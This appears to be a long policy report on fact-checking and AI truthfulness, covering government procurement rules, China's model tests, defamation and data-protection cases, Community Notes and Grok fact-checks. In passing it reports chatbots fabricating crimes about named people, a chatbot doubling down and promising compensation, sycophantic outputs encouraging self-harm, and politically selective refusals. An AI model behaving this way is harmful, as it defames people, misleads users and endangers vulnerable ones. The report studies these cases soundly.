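Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, collected posts from six platforms in four EU countries in March and April 2025. Professional fact-checkers labelled about 3,000 posts in each language. The share containing false or misleading claims ranged from 2.4% in Spanish to 10.9% in French. About 32% of the 95% checker's flags would be correct on the Spanish posts, and about 70% on the French ones.

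Those rates are probably too high for social media as a whole. On some platforms the researchers had to find posts by searching for keywords about topics like migration and health, and about half the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misinformation. The choice of keywords greatly affected the results. For Slovak posts, the plausible rates ranged from 2.7% to 9.4%, so between a third and two thirds of the checker's flags could be correct.

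A second, independent check can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose another checker, also 95% accurate, reviews all 68,000 flags from the first column. It would confirm 18,050 of the correct flags but only 2,450 of the wrong ones, so 88% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, as Uscinski suspects fact-checkers do, the second would remove far fewer of the wrong flags.

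### Facebook and the laboratory-origin hypothesis

Even a careful fact-checker can only use the evidence available at the time. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the Covid-19 virus was man-made, and it stopped less than four months later.

- **8 February 2021.** Facebook adds the claim that Covid-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it removes, after consulting health bodies including the World Health Organization (WHO). Many virologists think the virus is natural, and a prominent paper from 2020 has argued that its genome shows no sign of engineering. But nobody has found the animal that passed it to humans.
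- **9 February.** A WHO-led team visiting Wuhan calls a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Within days the WHO's director-general says that all hypotheses remain open.
- **30 March.** The team publishes its report. The director-general says that it did not examine the possibility of a laboratory accident thoroughly enough.
- **14 May.** Eighteen scientists write in the journal Science that an accidental release and a natural origin both remain viable.
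- **26 May.** President Biden says US intelligence agencies are divided and gives them 90 days to investigate further. Facebook stops removing the claim the same day.

The biggest change was that respected scientists and the president publicly treated the question as open, as the head of the WHO had already done in February. There was very little new evidence about the virus. Facebook could have known within a week of announcing its rule that the question was less settled than the rule implied.

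The rule also covered only part of the dispute, because a laboratory could have accidentally released a natural virus that it was studying. People often confused this idea with the claim that somebody had manufactured the virus, so a moderator could easily have done so too.

Nobody had shown that the banned claim was true. In August 2021 the intelligence agencies were still divided about the virus's origin, and most of them thought, with low confidence, that it had not been genetically engineered. Facebook's mistake was to treat a claim that lacked good evidence as if it had been disproved.

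PolitiFact made a similar mistake. *checking the fact checkers*, a blog post by the critic Friedman, cites a September 2020 check of a guest on Tucker Carlson's show who had argued that Covid came from a laboratory. PolitiFact withdrew the check in May 2021, explaining that scientists now disputed more widely whether the virus could have been manipulated.

An "unproven" rating would have avoided the problem. Snopes used one on 9 April 2021 for a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact was able to rate the rumour false. A reader who saw only the Snopes article got no definite answer, but Snopes had nothing to retract.

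### Do corrections change beliefs?

Allen and colleagues note that debunking a claim usually makes people believe it less. Researchers once worried that corrections might backfire and strengthen false beliefs, but Allen and colleagues report that later work has not supported this.

In one of the broadest tests of fact-checking, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in 2020 in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They showed some people a false claim alone and others the claim followed by a fact-check. The fact-checks reduced false belief by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas the false claim alone raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But Porter and Wood showed people the corrections, and someone who believes a rumour on social media may never see one.

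Corrections can also fail. John Carey and colleagues found that in Brazil, corrective information about the Zika virus did not reduce the false beliefs it targeted, and made some other beliefs about the disease less accurate. Similar information about yellow fever worked better.

People may also accept a correction without changing their politics. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans a fact-check of Trump's 2016 claims about crime, his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs about crime but liked him just as much as before.

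### Does it matter who makes the correction?

Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. Fact-checkers' warning labels reduce belief in false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though by less. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined the results of 21 American experiments that tested these labels on more than 14,000 participants in total. On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

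Government corrections can work too. Toni van der Meer and Yan Jin tested corrections about a disease outbreak on 700 American adults. Corrections from a government health agency and from the news media each improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than corrections from other social media users did. The experiment took place before Covid-19, when Americans argued much less about whether to trust health officials, so the same agency may be less effective now. A health agency correcting a medical rumour also has a much easier task than a ministry answering an accusation against itself.

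Haifeng Huang studied that harder case in China, using rumours that made the government look bad. Official rebuttals generally made internet users believe the rumours less, but often failed to restore the trust in government that the rumours had damaged. The rebuttals were more effective when the government produced solid, vivid evidence or won the support of a public figure seen as independent.

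Politicians can be persuasive when they correct a rumour that helps their own side. Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A Republican politician who rejected the rumour was the most effective source, because his party opposed the law and had reason to let the rumour spread. People had more reason to discount the same correction from a Democrat, who was defending his own party's law.

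We can't tell from these studies how much more a fact-checker persuades people than a government or a political opponent does, because the studies used different claims, countries and measures of belief. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups of people the same correction and change only the named source. They would also need to repeat the experiment in countries with very different levels of trust in government, because a label that reassures people in Sweden may have the opposite effect in Hungary.

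## How do governments judge the truthfulness of AI systems today?

Governments that want AI systems to be truthful have to put pressure on the companies that make them. The US government does this as a customer, by requiring truthfulness in its contracts, while China requires companies to test their chatbots before releasing them to the public. Courts and data-protection authorities act only when someone complains, usually about a false statement a chatbot has made about them. Their procedure is the fairest of the three, but they never see most false answers.

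### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the definitions:

- **Truth-seeking:** Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
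- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must not take political sides or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Hardly anyone would object to truth-seeking as the order defines it. The order's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would have prevented Facebook's mistake about the origin of Covid-19.

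Neutrality is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as ideology, and the order already partly defines it. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that count as DEI in an AI model, and it states that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth". Social scientists disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict what people do. An accurate chatbot would describe that disagreement, but the order might lead a company to prefer that its chatbot avoid the subject.

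The order gives three examples of AI models going wrong, and only the first is clearly a factual error. An image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google suspended the feature in February 2024. Another model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups, which is unequal treatment. A third told a user not to "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a bizarre moral judgement rather than a false statement of fact.

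### What vendors have to hand over

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-26-04, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), turned the order into instructions for agencies. The memorandum repeats both definitions but drops the words "such as DEI". In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Axios says the memorandum reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order.

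An agency that wants to buy a language model has to request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, for instance if the public will use the chatbot. This includes the developer's instructions on what the model should do when reliable information conflicts, results of tests for political bias, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

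The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for their staff to report answers that break either principle. The vendor's reporting channel can be an ordinary inbox. The memorandum sets no deadline for a reply and names nobody to decide whether the complaint is right.

Agencies are supposed to make these requirements "material" to the contract, so that they can end it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring also warns vendors about the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money through false claims (*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). A vendor that promises neutrality therefore takes a legal risk, even though the term has no precise definition.

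The memorandum has broad exemptions. It isn't binding for national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. For image generators, agencies need only follow it "where practicable", which Crowell finds notable because the order cited images as a problem. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

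### How the Energy Department applies it

On 8 May 2026 the Energy Department told its contracting officers how to carry out the memorandum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The department explained that the policy is complicated to apply to research.

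Parts of the clause are sensible quality control. Vendors must document the subjects on which their system is unreliable and warn users about them. If the department reports "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies, the vendor must take reasonable steps to fix them at its own expense. A single wrong answer doesn't trigger this duty, which is fair because every language model makes mistakes.

The neutrality part of the department's clause goes further than Trump's executive order. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements. The clause forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not anybody intended it. Taken literally, this conflicts with truth-seeking, because a chatbot that accurately answers that the 2020 presidential election was not stolen disadvantages the viewpoint that it was. The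 clause doesn't specify which principle takes precedence.

Vendors also have to test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester asks the same question twice, changing only the political side, and compares the answers. The comparison might show, for example, that a chatbot writes a flattering poem about one party's leader but refuses to write one about the other's.

Prompt pairs are much less useful for factual questions because they measure whether a chatbot treats both sides alike. Suppose one senator has made ten false statements about the budget and another has made two. A chatbot that correctly lists all twelve would look biased, and one that invents five for each senator would look balanced. To tell which chatbot is accurate, the tester needs someone to fact-check the senators' statements.

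### Who decides that an answer is untruthful?

Under the Energy Department's clause, the government decides whether a vendor has complied, with no provision for an independent reviewer. If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice, and the vendor must produce and carry out a plan to correct the problem. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, switch off parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or pursue termination.

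The vendor can appeal under the general law on federal contracts. It can take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims and argue that the department's finding was unreasonable. Other people affected by the decision have no comparable route. For example, if an agency makes a vendor change a chatbot's answer about a scientist's research, the scientist isn't a party to the contract, and the executive order expressly creates no rights that anybody can enforce in court.

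The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since moved away from the order's language. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had complained about the GSA's draft clause, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among their objections. The final version came out in late September 2026 and took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change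 that makes the model's answers less truthful.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

But the GSA kept the right to test models for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will she didn't know what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject a vendor over content they considered ideological.

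The rule on suspension may matter more than the wording of the test. A June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend it "at any time", so an official who dislikes a chatbot's answer doesn't have to show that the answer is false, and the vendor may never get a finding it can dispute. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still considers the clause much better than the drafts because it leaves less room for "political weaponization", though he thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

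The clause covers purchases in which the government puts its own data into a language model or gets data out of one, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from another law firm. The clause is provisional because formal rulemaking is still to come.

The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that reminds buyers that the two principles are mandatory and gives them model contract language, which they may adapt to the risk of each purchase. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to create "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for choosing AI. *Tech leader*, from the free-market think tank R Street, includes a critic's reply: "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary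 intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" Intelligence analysts may wait years to learn who was right about an adversary's intentions, so a benchmark would have to score how well a model handles uncertainty.

No agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract because a chatbot's answers were untruthful. This may mean that vendors comply, that agencies rarely check, or that agencies settle problems quietly.

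### A customer's choice or a government's version of the facts

Defenders of the order point out that the government is a customer. A tax office that offers taxpayers a chatbot has good reason to demand correct answers, as a bank would. The order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, and a company that rejects the terms can still sell to other customers. Crowell points out that M-26-04 doesn't forbid any particular model and that many developers already publish some of the information it requires.

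This is a good defence of most of the memorandum. Asking a company to disclose its instructions to a model is much less intrusive than telling it what the model should answer, and disclosure helps people of any political persuasion notice a slant. The order even lets vendors disclose ideological judgements instead of removing them. It has no such option for truth-seeking, so an agency still has to judge whether a model is truthful.

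The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that often opposes the Trump administration, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The worry is that companies will try to please one large customer by changing the models everyone uses. Crowell calls the US government the world's largest buyer of goods and services and notes that its rules can affect how companies develop their products. Trump plainly hoped for a wider effect. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him at the signing encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology."

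Companies can satisfy the government without changing their public chatbots by giving a government version different instructions, and some already sell separate government products. But a company worried about the False Claims Act might find it safer to train one cautious model for everybody. To measure how the contract terms affect public chatbots, researchers would have to compare the chatbots' answers to the same contested questions before and after the terms took effect.

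The administration's interest in truthful AI also extends to models it doesn't buy. On the day the budget office issued M-26-04, Trump signed an order telling the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". To apply that explanation, someone in government would have to decide which outputs were truthful before they were altered, including for models that no agency has bought. The same administration signed the 2026 consent decrees, which limit what some agencies may do about Americans' posts.

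No court has ruled on M-26-04, but two have considered how far the government can go in excluding an AI company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In August federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

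A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges split 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an "overly constrained" model would shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

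Although neither case was about whether Claude's answers were true, a similar dispute would arise if a company lost a contract over its chatbot's answers about, say, race or climate. The company would say the government was punishing a viewpoint, and the government would say it was rejecting a defective product. The Washington ruling suggests that the government would have the best chance of winning if it showed that the defect interfered with the work it bought the model to do. This would be easy to show if the chatbot misstated tax deadlines, but much harder if it described a scholarly dispute in words an official disliked.

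### Letters from state officials

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. Of the six chatbots asked to rank them from best to worst, three had put Trump last. Bailey regarded this as a factual error, citing Trump's record on Israel. He suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law and demanded internal documents about how they shaped their chatbots' answers.

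A ranking of presidents combines facts with a judgement about how much each fact matters. Someone who cares most about policy towards Israel will rank them differently from someone who cares most about far-right extremism at home. Bailey's complaint was about the order, although a chatbot could also get the underlying facts wrong. He also wrote to Microsoft, even though its chatbot had refused to give a ranking, according to the published results he relied on.

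The inquiry doesn't appear to have led to a lawsuit or a finding. Bailey left that September for a senior job at the FBI. Responding to a demand for documents still costs a company money, and the company learns which answers attract official attention. An official can make the demand without proving that anything was false. Like a referral to a platform, it may influence the company without anybody ever testing the official's claim.

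State officials have done better with narrower questions. Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told people that the deadline for putting a new presidential candidate on the ballot had passed in several states. Five secretaries of state complained to Elon Musk in August 2024, and Grok soon began directing people with election questions to an official voting website. The officials knew the deadlines because they ran the elections, and anyone could look up the dates.

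Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, took another good approach in his case against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records. His office questioned a measurable claim in an advertisement, so it didn't have to decide the right answer to any medical or political question. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which Paxton's office alleged was probably inaccurate. In September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the number.

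In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from both parties wrote to thirteen AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", after reports that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or self-harm. They asked for outside audits whose results the companies couldn't suppress. The letter wasn't legally binding, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to a notice on Crowell's website, but the unit's main task is to enforce safety laws.

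### China's test before release

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. A draft had required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only requires companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The political duties remained strict, and services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the country's image. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, adjust the model and report it to the authorities.

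A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before release. A technical document from February 2024, on which China later based a national standard, explains how companies should test a model. It lists 31 risks and sets these minimum requirements:

| What the test covers | Questions in the bank | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
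| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | At most 5% refused |

Companies can't pass by making a model refuse every political question, because it must give acceptable answers to some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

Few of the questions in the question bank have to be about accuracy. The document requires at least 50 questions for each risk involving socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and they apply mainly to specialised services such as medical advice. A bank of 2,000 questions could therefore contain as few as 40 on these two risks, or 2%. An answer counts as inaccurate if it seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding, so some correct theories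 would have counted as inaccurate when they were new.

Companies run the tests themselves or hire someone to do it, but the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the internet regulator were also questioning models directly. The regulator decides whether a service can register. The rules let users complain to the authorities but provide no hearing where anyone could argue that a forbidden answer is true.

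Political acceptability and accuracy conflict most obviously over events the government doesn't want discussed. In early 2025 journalists found that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek declined to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A test that counted only false statements would miss these refusals, so evaluations of truthfulness also need to record which questions a model won't answer.

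Chinese courts are more lenient about ordinary mistakes. A chatbot gave a man wrong information about a university's campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise, and that the law doesn't require a developer to guarantee that every answer is accurate. It also found that the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and that the man hadn't proved a loss.

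### False statements about named people

Defamation courts decide a narrower question than any of these officials. A person claims that a specific statement is false and harmful, the company responds, and a judge gives reasons that a higher court can review.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun laws, and it had invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters had no connection to the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons:

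- ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, and the journalist soon worked out that the accusation was false, so he hadn't reasonably taken it as fact.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the higher standard of fault for public figures.
- Walters had suffered no damage, since the journalist never published the claim.

Nobody disputed that the statement was false. The parties argued about whether OpenAI was to blame for it, a question that M-26-04 and the Chinese tests barely address. Cason's reasoning, unlike an agency's unexplained decision to suspend a model, was public, and Walters's lawyers could attack each part of it. The ruling may still seem too generous to OpenAI, because a company could escape liability for almost anything by telling users not to trust its product.

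A German court was tougher on xAI, the developer of Grok. The chatbot had written on X that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. Campact says it is funded by donations. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, and treated the chatbot's post as the company's own statement. The order was a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly on limited evidence and the defendant can contest. Campact obtained it in much less time than the nearly two years Walters's unsuccessful case took, but the court scrutinised the evidence less.

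Lawsuits can also end without a ruling. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Meta made him an adviser on ideological and political bias in its AI. He had a real grievance about a false statement, but the settlement gave him a say in how the chatbot handles politics generally. Other users had no part in the negotiation.

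European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand a correction without proving that the error damaged their reputation. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about him more broadly. The Austrian data-protection authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

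That month noyb filed a far more serious complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The false story included correct details about his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. Neither complaint appears to have produced a published decision.

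In May 2024 a task force of European data-protection authorities concluded that warning users about possible errors helps but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. Similar warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation suit in the US state of Georgia.

These procedures work only if somebody has a personal stake in the false statement. Holmen could complain because the story was about him. If a chatbot gives a million people the wrong dose of a common medicine, a patient who is harmed may be able to sue, but the error doesn't damage the others' reputations or misstate their personal data.

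## Can crowds or AI models replace official fact-checkers?

Courts and officials examine only a tiny share of the false statements people read. Two systems on the social network X cover far more. Volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts, and users ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The notes have proved accurate where researchers have checked them, but about nine in ten never appear publicly. Grok usually answers within about a minute. Professional fact-checkers don't agree with each other very often, and Grok agrees with them almost as often as they agree with each other. Both systems rely on journalists and fact-checkers for much of their evidence.

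### How Community Notes scores a note

X began Community Notes in 2021, when the company was still called Twitter. A contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. In a simple vote, the larger political camp could outvote the smaller one, so X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

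X's software predicts each rating by adding up four numbers. With the plain names that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses for the first three, the formula is:

predicted rating = general mood + rater friendliness + note helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

General mood is how generously people rate notes overall, and friendliness is how generous a particular rater is. The software has no data on anyone's politics, so it estimates viewpoints from past ratings. It places people who tend to disagree on opposite sides of a single scale, which in practice lines up closely with left and right. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes most of that approval to viewpoint. It counts approval that viewpoint can't explain as helpfulness.

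Suppose the general mood is 0.3, all raters are equally friendly (0), and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Two notes each get 20 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 9 of 10 | 18 of 18 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 9 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Helpfulness before adjustment | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness after adjustment | 0.41 | 0.14 |
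| Shown on X? | Yes | No |

Raters on the left and right both give Note A an average of 0.9, which is 0.6 above the baseline of 0.3. Note B averages 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The midpoint is 0.5, only 0.2 above the baseline, and the software attributes the gap between the two sides to viewpoint.

The adjustment in the table lowers the score of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with *k* ratings keeps a fraction *k* / (*k* + 9) of its score, so Note A, with 20 ratings, scores 0.6 × 20/29 = 0.41 and just passes X's threshold of 0.40. With ten equally good ratings, it would have scored only 0.32 and stayed hidden. X also applies further checks and recalculates all the numbers every hour.

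The formula measures agreement rather than truth, so both camps may approve a note that repeats a myth they share, and an accurate note will probably stay hidden if one camp dislikes it.

### Accurate notes that nobody sees

The best evidence that Community Notes are accurate comes from medicine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at X, cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But health claims often have an authoritative source to link to, so notes about wars or elections could easily be less accurate.

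Most notes are never published. According to Laprevotte, X shows 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, publishes 6%. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) counted 671,358 notes by language and found that X had shown 7.8% of those in English, 5.8% in Polish and 24.3% in Serbian. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no notes that raters found helpful. They also cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never appeared.

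Many of these notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every check except the helpfulness threshold. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them, and among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day. He proposes publishing a note when the ratings behind it are stronger, on every measure, than those behind several notes X has already shown. In a test on past data, this would have added about 36,000 notes, which raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's system published. But it would have shown the notes that both systems published only 0.9 hours sooner.

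Late notes do less to limit a post's spread because most people see the post early. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a note that appeared within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while one that appeared after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

A proposed note can spread a false claim even if X's system never approves it. In October 2025, somebody proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note was wrong and never approved, but people shared screenshots of it and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted tweet on it.

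### The volunteers' sources and incentives

Volunteers rarely cite professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues found links to accredited fact-checkers in 3.2% of notes. X showed 12.7% of the notes with such links and 8.1% of those without. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) used a broader list of fact-checking sources and found links to them in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of those rated helpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources.

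Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely "heavily" on professional fact-checking. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, though it is more accurate for claims that take days to research. Volunteers rely much more on journalism in general, since more than half of the links in an earlier sample went to news sites. Volunteers can easily find and summarise a reporter's work, but they rarely interview witnesses or request records themselves.

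X also gives volunteers a reason to agree with each other. Since September 2022, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the eventual outcome. This discourages trolls but also rewards guessing what the majority will decide. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after the change, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2% and its members' ratings moved towards the majority's. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

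Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the rule may not have caused all of the change. People who had been rating before the rule shifted more than newcomers did, which partly addresses this concern.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.67 million English-language requests that X users made from February to September 2025, asking Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post. They found that the two chatbots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked and flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%.

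Renault and his co-authors also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. In an early sample of 100, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

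Grok was almost as good as another professional by this measure. But the professionals disagreed so often that the measure can't show who was right. They also couldn't choose what to check, as in the study of articles selected by Facebook.

Wack and Warren's own study covers 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, only 3.3% displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok. Of Grok's clear verdicts, 51.4% were "true". In a smaller sample, verdicts from Perplexity's model matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These agreement rates are much higher than in the 2025 study, partly because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts Perplexity's model couldn't resolve.

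Grok and the volunteers sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Among posts that displayed a note and had a clear verdict from Grok, Grok had called roughly a fifth true. Both may have been right in some of these cases, because 37% of the notes on the posts Grok called true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

Finer distinctions are harder for chatbots. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Without outside help, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale that gives each of PolitiFact's grades equal weight, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. They still did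 poorly with web search and extra reasoning, but did much better with evidence that people had selected for quality.

Newer models may well score higher. The test is also part of the problem, since other fact-checkers often disagree with PolitiFact's middle grades. But a chatbot that needs curated evidence still depends on the people who curate it.

The results for five newer systems also suggest that nuance is the difficulty. Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* summarises a company's May 2026 test on 1,000 claims submitted by users. The systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were unanimous on only 328 claims. On 343 claims, at least two systems gave ratings that were two or more steps apart on a four-step scale.

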